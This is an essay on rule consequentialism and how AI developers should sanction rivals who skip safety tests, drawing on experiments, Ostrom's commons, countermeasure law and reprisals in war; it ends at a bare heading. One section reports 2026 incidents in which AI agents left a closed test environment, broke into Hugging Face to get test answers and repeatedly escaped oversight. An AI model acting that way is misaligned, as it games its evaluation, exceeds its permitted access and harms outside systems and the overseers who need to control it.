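Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, varied the severity of punishment as well. Their 339 students played in groups of three for fifty rounds, and each chose between giving all 20 tokens and giving none. In half of the conditions, the public record showed "no contribution" for 10% of the contributions that players really made. It never showed a contribution that a player had not made. The error thus resembled the innocent developer's missing report. Regular punishment took 3 tokens for each token spent, up to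 a limit, and strong punishment took 6 without limit. Average earnings per round were as follows:

| | No punishment | Regular punishment | Strong punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate records | 22.80 | 23.66 | 25.45 |
| Some false records | 22.02 | 19.10 | 23.48 |

More severe punishment went with higher earnings when records were accurate, but when some records were false, regular punishment lowered earnings. That fall is statistically significant in the regression analysis but not in a simpler comparison of group averages. With false records, strong punishment raised contributions to about 16 tokens out of 20, so severity arguably made up for some of the bad evidence, but it only brought earnings back to roughly the level of groups that could not punish.

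A bad record is also weaker evidence of a breach when more people follow the rule. Under strong punishment, players contributed about 80% of the time, so on average about 29% of the "no contribution" records must have been false. Without punishment, they contributed about 20% of the time, and the share was under 3%. The same is true of missing reports. A missing report would mean an 82% chance that the tests were skipped if half of all releases skipped them, but a 33% chance if one in ten did. Suspected breaches therefore need more careful investigation when most developers follow a norm than when most ignore it.

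In both experiments, players who were punished after contributing tended to contribute less afterwards. Grechenig and colleagues conclude that high standards of proof are worth having even if they sometimes rule out sanctions. They also advise against compensating for weak evidence with a weaker sanction, because mild punishment in doubtful cases caused the damage. Milder responses can still have a lower standard of proof, as long as each response is withheld until the evidence meets its own standard. The advice doesn't apply to a private query, which improves the evidence and punishes nobody.

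The players in these games were strangers with small sums at stake, and they could not ask a suspect what had happened. The results are therefore a better guide to what goes wrong when people can't ask than to how rivals would behave when they can. Deciding on punishment jointly may also help. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, found that groups cooperated more and earned more when they punished by majority vote than when individuals punished on their own, even with imperfect information.

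### Why the developer broke the rule

Proving that someone broke a rule does not show why they broke it, and the reason affects which response would help. Kugelberg and Stemplowska note in *Partial Compliance Theory* that noncompliance has different sources and that philosophers sometimes use the word even for innocent conduct that falls short of a standard.

The measured response in the earlier comparison is best suited to *deliberate breach*, such as skipping the tests to release sooner.

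Nobody chooses an *accident*, so a sanction can't deter one directly. If the developer took reasonable precautions, the others should expect it to disclose what happened, repair the harm and fix the cause. If it did not, it was negligent, and a sanction may be worthwhile because it can make people more careful in future.

*Inability* calls for help. A small firm may lack the specialists to test for dangerous biological abilities, and larger rivals could lend it tools or evaluators. But a firm that can't test its model can usually still comply by waiting to release it until someone has tested it. If the firm refuses help and releases the model untested, the breach is deliberate.

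Developers may also *disagree in good faith about what a rule means*, for example about whether a new version of an old model needs a full set of tests. They should settle the meaning for the future, preferably with a neutral party's help, and sanction only those who then ignore the agreed meaning. Since any developer can claim to have misunderstood, the others should check whether it announced its reading before the dispute, asked about unclear wording, and kept to that reading when doing so was inconvenient.

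Finally, a rival may *never have accepted the rule*, in which case it hasn't broken a promise. If the rule is only a convention, such as a common format for reports, the other developers should try persuasion and can reserve the scheme's benefits for its members. But on Hooker's theory, a duty not to endanger the public binds even people who reject it, so a developer can't escape that duty by declining to sign.

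The accusers should have to prove the breach, but the accused developer should have to support any excuse, because it holds the records that would show an accident or a lack of staff. Even careful accusers will sometimes sanction an innocent firm. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss officials who, through no fault of their own, imprison an innocent person on good evidence. The officials may still owe the prisoner a remedy because they acted deliberately. By the same reasoning, developers that sanction an innocent rival should withdraw the charge as publicly as they made it and restore what they took away.

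### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, a Californian law that makes large AI developers publish safety frameworks and keep to them. OpenAI had classed the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required a model with that rating to have safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released this one without them.

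OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only for models that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests had not shown such autonomy, though it conceded that the tests measured it only indirectly. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity in the documents. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and public reports show no ruling since.

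The two sides mostly disagreed about what the framework meant and whether the model had the relevant autonomy. More evidence about OpenAI's conduct would not settle what the framework meant. OpenAI stated its reading openly in the safety report released with the model, which counts in its favour, but it also wrote the framework and could have clarified it at any time. It also treated uncertainty inconsistently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company classed the model as High without definitive evidence because it could not rule the danger out, yet on autonomy the company took the lack of a positive result as grounds for doing less.

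Given this evidence, a rival could fairly have criticised the clause's unclear wording and asked OpenAI to explain how it interpreted the clause and to rewrite it. The evidence did not justify accusing OpenAI of a deliberate breach or ceasing to cooperate with it.

The argument returned in July, when OpenAI models broke into another company's systems. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project's founder said those models clearly had long-range autonomy. They were different models, so their behaviour can't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do. But experts were now also asking whether OpenAI had reached the "Critical" level at which it had promised to halt development, and the founder granted that the wording left room for dispute there too. Each time a company relies on the vagueness of rules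 it wrote itself, it becomes harder to believe that it is acting in good faith.

### Agents that entered outside systems

In several incidents in 2026, including the one in July, developers' *agents* (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) entered outside systems during tests. Two OpenAI models left a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to their test.

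California sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If the state proves this, OpenAI was negligent even though it did not intend the attack. A developer that knows its models may behave destructively has to take precautions against that, and cannot excuse itself by blaming the model.

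According to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This reply helps OpenAI if it shows that even careful developers could not have prevented such incidents, but hurts it if it shows that the danger was well known. Common practice can't by itself settle whether OpenAI was negligent, since a whole industry can be careless. California also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is alarming, but how much it proves about negligence depends on how serious the failures were, how many tests OpenAI ran, and what it changed after each one.

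The burden of taking precautions also matters. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August that stronger safeguards had caused great expense and delay. The company still paused some work on a later model until it had better controls, and asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation. Those are the right responses to an accident. They also show that stronger precautions were possible, though not that OpenAI should have seen the need for them before July. After July, no leading developer could plausibly call the danger unforeseen, so a similar intrusion would be harder to excuse.

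The investigation also shows how hard silence can be to interpret. The state subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and later accused the company of stonewalling. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A company that expects a lawsuit has reasons to say little whether or not it was careless, so its silence is weaker evidence of carelessness than an unanswered private letter from a rival.

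Rivals also depend on one another's disclosures to learn about such failures. If they punished every reported accident, developers would report fewer. The response rule should therefore be more lenient toward accidents that developers promptly disclose, and reserve sanctions for concealment, negligence, and failure to fix a known fault.

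## How severe the response should be

Suppose the other nine developers are confident that the tenth deliberately skipped its tests to release a model sooner. They still have to decide how severe the penalty should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view it calls full rule-consequentialism, on which the rules with the best consequences also determine the penalty.

### The smallest sanction that deters

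A developer that cares only about profit compares its gain from a breach, *g*, with its expected loss from the sanction. If a sanction would make it lose *S*, and the probability of being sanctioned is *p*, its expected loss is *pS*. The sanction deters the breach when *pS* ≥ *g*. The tenth developer gains 10 units by skipping its tests, so if it has an even chance of escaping the sanction, *S* must be at least 20. It may escape because nobody finds out, because the evidence doesn't meet the standard of proof, or because the other developers prefer to ignore the breach.

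This figure rises if developers are sometimes sanctioned wrongly. If a developer that runs its tests still has a probability *q* of being sanctioned, testing lowers its risk only from *p* to *q*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*S* ≥ *g*. *S* must then be at least about 21 if *q* is 2%, as in the example of the private query, and at least 50 if *q* is 30%.

The condition sets a minimum sanction but no maximum. A sanction of 200 would deter the tenth developer even if the others caught only one breach in twenty, so they could investigate much less. But very large sanctions impose burdens that the condition doesn't account for.

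The harm from wrongful sanctions is the easiest to calculate. Suppose each of the nine honest developers has a 2% chance a year of being wrongly sanctioned. With a sanction of 20 units, they would lose an average of 3.6 units a year in total. At 200 units, the loss would be 36, which is more than the 30 units that stopping the tenth developer's yearly breach would save.

A firm that stands to lose 200 units will spend heavily on lawyers, counter-accusations and concealment, so *p* tends to fall as *S* rises. A harsher sanction can therefore deter less. If the others triple the sanction from 20 to 60, and the tenth developer then hides its conduct so well that *p* drops from one half to one eighth, its expected loss falls from 10 to 7.5.

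Another consideration is *marginal deterrence*, which means giving someone who will break a rule anyway a reason to break it less badly. Imagine a firm under unusual pressure that would gain 25 units by skipping only its biological tests and 30 by skipping every test. If either breach brings a sanction of 40 half the time, the firm nets 5 on average from skipping the biological tests and 10 from skipping every test, so it skips them all. If the sanction for skipping only the biological tests is 20, the firm nets 15 from that breach and still 10 from skipping every test, so it runs the remaining tests. The lighter sanction still deters an ordinary firm that would gain 8 from skipping the biological tests, because the sanction averages 10.

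Finally, somebody has to be willing to impose the sanction. Most people are reluctant to ruin a firm over a single offence, so a code that requires it is harder to teach. Even if the teaching succeeds, managers who have learned to treat every lapse by a rival as unforgivable may treat their own engineers' lapses the same way, and engineers who expect that will hide their mistakes.

### When the sanction is lost cooperation

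Developers can't fine one another, but they can stop sharing research, tools or computing capacity with a rival. Suppose this cooperation is worth 4 units a year to the tenth developer, and the others withdraw it starting the year after a breach. Losing it for one year would not offset a gain of 10, so the withdrawal must last longer.

The answer depends on how much the developer cares about the future. Economists express this with a *discount factor*, the value today of one unit a year from now. With a factor of 0.9, losing 4 units next year counts as a loss of 3.6 now, losing them the year after counts as 3.24, and so on. Write δ for the discount factor and *n* for the number of years. With *p* at one half, withdrawal deters the breach when

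½ × 4 × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) ≥ 10,

so the sum in brackets must reach 5. At δ = 0.9, seven years of withdrawal give an expected loss of 9.4 units and eight years give 10.3. It therefore takes eight years without cooperation to deter one breach.

If the withdrawal is permanent, the sum equals δ / (1 − δ), which reaches 5 only when δ is at least 5/6. A developer with a δ of 0.8 expects to lose 8 units even if the others never cooperate with it again, so it skips the tests.

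This is a problem in an AI race, because some developers believe that the next few years will decide which companies matter. If the tenth developer thinks only the next five years count, even permanent withdrawal has an expected loss of just 7.4 units. A steady risk that the cooperation will stop mattering has a similar effect. If the developer sees a one-in-four chance each year that the race will end, or that it will no longer need its rivals' research, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675, and the expected loss falls to about 4 units. Starting from a factor of 0.9, permanent withdrawal no longer deters a breach once the yearly risk exceeds about 7%. The race may also raise the gain from a breach, if a few months' lead is worth more than 10 units.

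The others can deter more by improving detection than by lengthening the withdrawal. If they raise *p* from 50% to 90%, a four-year withdrawal is enough to deter a developer with a discount factor of 0.9. The impatient developer with a factor of 0.675 would still skip its tests, and deterring it requires a sanction that takes effect sooner or is more severe.

A separate problem is that all this assumes the others will stay away for eight years, even when renewing the partnership would benefit everyone.

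### Kaplow and Shavell's optimal moral system

Kaplow and Shavell (2007), in *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior*, apply the economic theory of sanctions, which usually concerns fines and prisons, to conscience. They imagine a planner who wants to maximise welfare, much as a rule consequentialist does in choosing a code. The planner can teach people to feel guilt when they do certain acts, and virtue, the pleasure of having behaved well, when they refrain.

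In the model, an act brings the person who does it a benefit *u* and harms others by *h*. Ideally people would act only when *u* is greater than *h*. Without moral feelings, they act whenever *u* is above zero. With them, they act only when *u* exceeds the guilt they would feel plus the virtue they would give up. If teaching were free and perfectly precise, the planner could match the guilt to the harm of every act. Kaplow and Shavell assume instead that

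- teaching costs something, and more as the feeling gets stronger;
- the feeling must be equally strong across a whole group of acts, such as all lies of a certain kind, because people think in categories and would talk themselves out of guilt that depended on fine details;
- people can feel only so much guilt or virtue, because repetition numbs them.

Under the best system, then, some harmful acts still happen, and the rule deters some harmless acts because they belong to a mostly harmful group. The planner accepts both kinds of mistake because the downsides of eliminating them would outweigh the benefits.

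The right amount of guilt for an act can be less than the harm it does. In one example, acts in a certain group do 1 unit of harm on average, and people would commit them half the time if they felt no guilt. The best level of guilt is only 0.5. At that level, people still commit the act one time in eight, but stronger guilt would be harder to teach and would hurt everyone who acted anyway, and these drawbacks would outweigh the extra deterrence.

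The sanction can also be greater than the harm, because an effective sanction rarely has to be applied. Suppose a developer would gain 42 units from a release that harms others by 40, and would certainly face a sanction that benefits nobody. If the sanction is 40, the developer goes ahead, and the overall result is 42 − 40 − 40, or −38. If the sanction is 42, the developer holds back and nobody loses anything. A tax would not need this adjustment, because the government keeps the money. Guilt, shame and lost cooperation are pure losses, so a rule consequentialist has reason either to make them severe enough to deter or to use them sparingly.

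Kaplow and Shavell also argue that, because moral feelings are scarce, the planner should rely on whichever feeling people will have less often. That is guilt when most people keep a rule, and virtue when few do. If nine out of ten developers test their models, it is better to blame the tenth than to praise the nine. If only four test, it is better to praise those four. The numbing effect is also a reason not to denounce a rival for every late report.

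Kaplow and Shavell's model mainly covers people's own consciences. They add that blame from others works only if those others know what happened and are motivated to respond, and if the person blamed cares about their opinion. Like Paulson, they suggest that people may acquire this motivation when they learn the rule. A planner could also attach moral feelings to the act of blaming, which is close to what a response rule does. The model leaves out the legal system, although Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that the best use of morality depends on it. Developers have less need of harsh sanctions of their own where a regulator can impose large fines.

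### Graduated sanctions in shared-resource communities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations, often with little help from the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed features that the lasting ones shared. One was *graduated sanctions*, which meant that people who broke the rules were likely to face penalties that depended on the seriousness and context of the offence. The first penalty was often surprisingly small.

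The Japanese villages she describes employed patrols to catch people who cut wood or grass on common land out of season. A patrolman might demand cash and saké from an offender. The village could also impose larger fines, which varied with the gravity of the offence and how quickly and sincerely the offender made amends. In extreme cases it could ostracise or banish someone. In one incident a patrolman found thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles before the permitted date. They needed the poles to save their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. Their penalty was a donation to the village school.

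Small fines like these often fall below the deterrence condition. Ostrom's explanation is that most villagers will follow the rules as long as others do. For them, a small penalty reminds the offender and reassures everyone else that breaches are noticed, while a heavy one for a lapse under pressure would breed resentment. It is hard to tell from her evidence how much the graduated sanctions contributed, because the communities that failed usually lacked several of the features she identified.

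A mild first sanction also leads to avoidable losses when the offender is an opportunist. Suppose the tenth developer loses 4 units for its first proven breach and 20 for any later one. With *p* at one half, the expected loss from the first sanction is 2, against a gain of 10, so the developer skips its tests until someone catches it. That takes two breaches on average, at a net loss of 60 units, whereas a sanction of 20 from the start would have prevented both. A *graduated response* is worth that loss only if many of the apparent offenders are innocent, careless or mistaken about the rule, so that a mild first sanction spares them a heavy one and still gets them to comply.

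A village forest can survive two episodes of illegal woodcutting, but if an untested model could cause irreversible harm, the first response has to be much stronger. The villages Ostrom studied likewise raised penalties for more serious offences and for repeated ones.

### Countermeasures between states

States, like AI developers, have no authority above them that reliably enforces their obligations. When one state breaks its obligations to another, international law allows the injured state to suspend some of its own obligations in return, which is called a *countermeasure*. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in articles it adopted in 2001 and explains them in its commentary, *Countermeasures*.

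The injured state must first call on the other to comply, give notice of what it intends to do, and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. It may act only against the state responsible, and only to make that state stop the breach and repair the harm, not to punish it. As far as possible, it should choose measures that it can later reverse. If it was wrong about the breach, its countermeasure is itself a breach. Some obligations stay in force whatever the other side has done, including the ban on using force and the duty to respect fundamental human rights. The injured state must end its countermeasures as soon as the other has complied, according to the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001).

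These conditions apply only to acts that would otherwise be unlawful, not to merely unfriendly ones such as cutting voluntary aid. Ending research sharing that no contract requires is like cutting aid, while refusing to deliver computing capacity that a rival has already paid for is closer to a countermeasure. Developers may have good reasons to keep to the same limits in both cases, but the law of countermeasures doesn't show that they must.

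The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. A dispute between France and the United States shows how loose this standard is. In the 1970s France refused to let the airline Pan Am switch to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast. The United States responded by ordering a halt to all Air France flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators held in 1978 that this response was not clearly disproportionate, even though it was economically harsher than France's refusal, because an important principle of air transport policy was also at stake. They admitted that they could judge only approximately, and one of them had serious doubts about the result.

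In the other case, Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The International Court of Justice found in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty without justification, but that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. So a real breach does not justify every response, and whether a response is proportionate depends on the importance of what the target loses as well as its price.

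Ending a sanction once the offender complies seems to conflict with the calculation that withdrawal must last eight years. If the others resumed cooperation as soon as the tenth developer tested its next model, that developer could keep the 10 units it had gained. The law prevents this by counting reparation as part of compliance. Suppose the others withdraw cooperation until the developer makes amends worth 20 units, for example by pulling the model, paying for independent tests and compensating anyone it harmed. At a discount factor of 0.9, the developer would lose 36 units if cooperation never resumed, so it prefers to make amends. Since it has an even chance of escaping the sanction, its expected loss from a breach is 10 units, just enough to deter it. This threat deters about as well as eight years of exclusion, but the actual exclusion may last only weeks, and some of the amends go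 to the people harmed. The scheme fails with a developer whose effective discount factor is 0.675, because it values the lost cooperation at only about 8 units and would rather do without it than make amends.

### Reprisals in war

A *reprisal* in war is an otherwise unlawful act that one side commits to make the other stop breaking the laws of war. The classic rules resemble those for countermeasures. The injured side should warn the enemy first, keep the reprisal proportionate, and stop when the enemy obeys the rules again. But reprisals usually fall on people who had no part in the original breach. The law now protects prisoners of war and the wounded from reprisals. Whether it protects all civilians is still disputed, and New Paradigms Forum's *Are Belligerent Reprisals Against Civilians Legal* notes that traditional doctrine allowed reprisals against them.

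Rule-utilitarian thinking about the laws of war starts from Richard Brandt's *Utilitarianism and the rules of war* (1972). Brandt asked which rules rational and impartial people would choose if they did not know which side they would be on, and answered that they would choose the rules with the greatest expected welfare. Philosoblog's *Brandt, Utilitarianism, and the Rules of War* (2008) describes one restriction he accepted, that the rules must leave each country free to use enough force to overpower its enemy, because no country will accept less. The post objects that if one fact about human nature can limit the rules, others could too, and that impartial people might refuse to show an aggressor mercy at its victims' expense even when mercy maximised welfare. The second objection applies to utilitarianism in general, but the first matters for developers, because a response rule that they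 will predictably ignore in a crisis has little value.

Brandt returned to the subject in a paper on tactical nuclear weapons, printed in Rains and McRee's *The Proceedings of the War and Morality Symposium* (1980). He argued that commanders need rules simple enough to apply in combat without having to weigh the long-run consequences themselves. He cited, as an example, an American army rule against using an atomic weapon that would cause more than 5% civilian casualties, except in a great emergency. He thought deterrence requires a readiness to use the weapon. But he also held that enemy soldiers' lives count equally, that an army should destroy no more than it needs to bring the enemy to reasonable negotiations, and that the importance of the dispute limits how much violence is justified. He thought nobody should use an atomic weapon to stop minor border raids, even if it would work and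 the enemy could not reply in kind.

On Brandt's standard, only the effect on the enemy's future conduct can justify killing prisoners in reprisal. The deterrence condition suggests that this effect is strongest where breaking the rules brings little military advantage, since a modest reprisal then outweighs the gain. No tolerable reprisal would deter a breach that might win the war. Reprisals also look much like new breaches, so each side can believe it is only responding to the other. Nagel, in *War and Massacre*, adds a utilitarian reason for restraint: an exception that seems justified by its results in one conflict may set a precedent with disastrous effects later.

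In *On Good People*, Jenkins (2014) proposes a rule-consequentialist view on which an act in war is wrong if it is forbidden by the code that would best minimise the horror of war, once soldiers and policymakers had internalised it. When an enemy breaks the rules, the political theorist Michael Walzer allows soldiers to violate them only in a supreme emergency, such as an imminent Nazi conquest of Europe. Jenkins finds this too strict. Hooker holds that we need not follow a rule toward people who break it when following it would require a significant sacrifice. Jenkins finds this too permissive, because significant sacrifices are routine in war and soldiers could abandon the rules at the enemy's first violation. He thinks soldiers should bear a substantial burden before they break a rule, and that the more important the rule, the greater the danger needed to justify breaking it.

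Jenkins admits that he can't say exactly how large the burden should be and relies on intuition. He also doesn't separate the question of whether soldiers may protect themselves by breaking a rule that the enemy ignores from the question of whether they may carry out a reprisal. The first is about release from a primary rule. A reprisal is meant to change the enemy's behaviour, so those who carry it out need evidence that it will, however much they have suffered.

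### The features that recur

The three bodies of rules developed in very different settings, but they overlap considerably.

| | Shared resources | Countermeasures | Reprisals in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a heavy sanction | A small penalty | A demand, notice and an offer to negotiate | A warning |
| Limit on severity | Seriousness, context and amends | Injury, gravity and the rights at stake | Proportion to the enemy's breach |
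| Protected from the sanction | Varies by community | Other states' rights and basic human rights | Prisoners and the wounded; civilians in dispute |
| When it ends | Often when the offender makes amends | When the state complies and repairs the harm | When the enemy returns to the rules |

Rule consequentialism explains most of this. Starting with a demand or a small penalty gives an innocent party the chance to answer before it suffers serious harm. Ending the sanction when the offender complies gives it a reason to comply. Reversible measures reduce the damage from mistakes. Sanctions should avoid bystanders because hurting them adds harm and invites revenge, often without putting much pressure on the people who made the decision. A developer should therefore not withhold an urgent safety warning from a rival's users because of a dispute with the rival.

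The theory also explains why these limits should be fairly rigid. *The Pseudo Kindness of Wartime Lawbreakers* argues that the laws of war aim to reduce overall harm, but that an unqualified rule does not permit a soldier to break it just because doing so seems likely to reduce harm. A rule consequentialist would expect this, since people in the middle of a conflict are poor judges of when an exception is justified.

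Proportionality is harder to reconcile with deterrence. Marginal deterrence and the risk of retaliation both favour milder sanctions for milder breaches. But the sanction needed to deter a breach depends on the offender's gain and chance of escape, while the law of countermeasures limits sanctions mainly by the victim's injury. In the ten-developer example, a breach harms others by 40 units. If sanctions may not exceed 40, they can deter a gain of 10 only when *p*, the chance of catching a breach, is at least one quarter. If the others catch only one breach in ten, deterrence requires a sanction of 100, which is above the limit.

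A rule consequentialist can reply that breaches that are hard to detect are usually also hard to prove, so harsher sanctions would hit more innocent firms. That is often true, but some breaches, such as forging a test report, are easy to hide but unmistakable once discovered. For these, a rule consequentialist should accept a sanction much more severe than the injury, while someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve only what matches their offence should not. The existing rules seem closer to the view that sanctions should match the offence, or at least to the belief that parties who judge their own cases can't be trusted to impose harsher ones.

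The theory recommends some departures from custom, though Walzer would say that it contributes too little here. Shaw, who defends the utilitarian account of the laws of war, reports Walzer's complaint that utilitarianism can approve the customs we already have but cannot produce them. The complaint has some force, because a sufficiently determined theorist can find a hidden benefit in almost any custom. But the theory favours harsher sanctions than are customary for forged reports, and a stronger first response where a single breach could do irreversible harm. It also gives a reason to doubt that withdrawing cooperation will restrain a company that expects the race to be over in three years, even though it can work well among villagers who expect their grandchildren to share the same forest.

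## Carrying out a sanction that does no good in the single case

Even a sanction of the right size deters rivals only if they believe someone will impose it. Once a developer has released an untested model, punishing the developer can't undo the release and usually hurts the punishers too. But if everyone declines to punish breaches on these grounds, developers have no reason to fear a sanction beforehand.

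Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that is best to announce is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rawls' Two Concepts of Rules and the Time Inconsistency Problem* gives the example of a professor who announces a hard final exam so that the students will study. By the end of the term, the professor would rather cancel the exam than grade it. The students foresee this, so they don't study.

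### A threat in two stages

Suppose one of the nine law-abiding developers, the partner, has a joint research project with the tenth. The rest of the project is worth 12 units to the tenth developer and 5 to the partner. The partner announces that it will end the project if the tenth skips the tests on its next model. The tenth then decides whether to run them. The partner is sure to find out, and then decides whether to end the project. As before, skipping the tests gains the tenth developer 10 units and harms everyone else by 40.

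| | Tenth developer | Partner's gain from the project | Harm from the breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth tests, project continues | 12 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| Tenth skips, project continues | 22 | 5 | −40 | −13 |
| Tenth skips, partner ends project | 10 | 0 | −40 | −30 |

After a breach, the partner loses 5 units if it ends the project. If it cares about everyone's good, it has even more reason to back down, because the total loss is 17 units. The tenth developer can work this out in advance. It expects 22 units from skipping the tests and 12 from running them, so it skips them. If it were certain that the partner would end the project, it would expect only 10 units from skipping the tests and would run them. Even without certainty, an 83% or higher chance of the partner ending the project would be enough to deter it.

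The outcome is therefore −13 instead of 17, even though the partner never picks the worse of the options in front of it.

### Blaming only when blame does good

*Direct* consequentialists judge each sanction by its own results. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* traces this view of blame to the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who held that we should blame people when blaming them does the most good, not simply because they failed to do the most good. On this view the partner should keep the project going.

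The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a paradox for theories that judge acts, ways of making decisions and sanctions separately. Suppose a developer follows the best available procedure for deciding on a release, and the release still turns out worse than waiting would have been. If blaming the developer would frighten careless firms into testing more, such a theory calls for blame, even though the developer followed the procedure it recommends. The theory could even call for blaming someone who deliberately chose the best act.

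A direct consequentialist can remove the contradiction by treating whether someone acted badly and whether we should blame them as different questions. Similarly, a doctor may have good reason to quarantine a patient who has done nothing wrong. But if developers knew that their rivals blamed people on this basis, they could no longer tell from a public rebuke whether the target had done anything wrong. Julia Driver has also replied to the paradox, as have Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer.

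Hooker ties blame to kinds of act instead. He starts from the proposal that an act is wrong if and only if punishing the person who did it would do the most good. The philosopher Alastair Norcross objects that two people might do the same thing, with the same intentions and results, when punishing only one of them would be useful. The proposal then implies that only that person acted wrongly. To avoid this, Hooker calls an act wrong if punishing, or at least blaming, almost any competent adult who does it would do the most good. Norcross prefers to rank acts as better or worse without calling any of them wrong. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), he still defends this approach against the complaint that it doesn't properly accommodate blame.

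In 1967 D. H. Hodgson argued that a direct consequentialist can't deter anyone if people know how he thinks. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, restates the argument with a dictator called Rex, who punishes only to deter, and only when punishing does good. Suppose everyone knows there will be exactly ten chances to offend. Punishing the tenth offence can't deter anything, so Rex won't do it, and everyone knows this. Punishing the ninth could help only by making people expect punishment for the tenth, which they already know won't come. The same reasoning applies to every earlier offence, so Rex never punishes. If the chances never end, Hodgson argues, people who expect Rex to punish later offences will expect it whatever he does today, so he has no reason to punish today's.

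Regan replies that both versions assume nothing Rex does can change what people expect. If punishing one offence makes people expect punishment for the next, it does some good, and Rex may have enough reason to do it. If their expectations can't change, punishment is useless and Rex is right not to punish.

This reply is convincing, but it helps the partner only if someone is watching who could still commit a breach. Each breach causes a net loss of 30 units and ending the project causes a loss of 17, so ending it does more good than harm only if it raises the chance of preventing one later breach by more than about 57 percentage points. The two-stage example has no later breach to prevent.

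### Judging the practice

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, separates the reasons for having a practice from the reasons for an act within it. He imagines a son asking why a certain man went to jail, and the father answering that the man robbed a bank. If the son asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father talks about protecting people. A judge looks back at what the accused did, while a legislator looks ahead to what a system of punishment will achieve. On this account, a utilitarian can defend the system by its results without letting judges decide each case that way.

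To show why judges shouldn't have that freedom, Rawls invents "telishment", an institution whose officials may frame an innocent person during a crime wave if they think it would benefit society. Nobody could tell whether a convict was guilty, and everyone would fear being next. Rawls compares punishment to a price system, which can't guide people if prices change at random or buyers learn them only after agreeing to buy. Letting officials waive penalties that seem pointless is much less sinister than telishment, but it also makes penalties less effective at guiding people, because an offender can hope to negotiate a smaller penalty after the breach.

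Rawls's discussion of promises fits the partner better than his discussion of punishment, which he defines as something that legal authorities impose after a trial. He argues that the point of promising is to give up the freedom to do whatever seems best when the time comes, so that other people can plan. Someone who breaks a promise can't excuse it just by saying that breaking it was best on the whole, though a utilitarian would accept the excuse that keeping it would have had extremely severe consequences. The partner's announcement works in a similar way. Unlike someone who has been promised something, the tenth developer would be glad to see the partner break its word, but the other developers may have relied on the announcement when they decided to run their own tests.

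Rule consequentialism also explains why anyone would believe the announcement. If the partner's managers have accepted the rule, and breaking their word would make them feel guilt as bad for them as losing 6 units, they will end the project even though doing so loses them 5. A rival that knows this will run its tests. This works only if the rival does know it, however, and companies replace their managers, sometimes with people who may not have accepted the rule.

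### Finding out who else is willing

Regan proposes a theory he calls *co-operative utilitarianism*. Under this theory, each person should first identify the others who are willing and able to work together for the best results. They should then do their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. Regan credits the economist Roy Harrod with a similar idea.

Suppose two developers supply research to the tenth, which can manage with either one. If both stop, the total loss is 17 units, but they prevent a later breach that would have caused a net loss of 30. If only one stops, it gives up a useful partnership without preventing the breach. When each expects the other to continue, each does best by continuing, so two direct consequentialists can miss a gain of 13 units without either making a mistake. Under Regan's theory, each should find out whether the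 other is willing to stop and, if so, they should stop together.

Regan wants a theory to be *adaptable*, meaning that the people who follow it, however few, together produce the best results they can, given what everyone else does. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010) points out that various forms of rule consequentialism fail this test when only one person follows them, because that person does what would be best if everyone did it. A developer following such a rule might boycott the tenth alone and achieve nothing. Regan's theory avoids both this problem and Podgorski's complaint about judging acts by distant worlds.

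However, it doesn't seem to solve the problem of the failed threat. In the two-stage example, even perfectly willing cooperators would find after the release that their best plan was to keep the project going. They would have to bind themselves beforehand, for instance with a contract that automatically ends the project after a breach, and a direct consequentialist would have the same reason to sign it.

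### Punishing those who fail to punish

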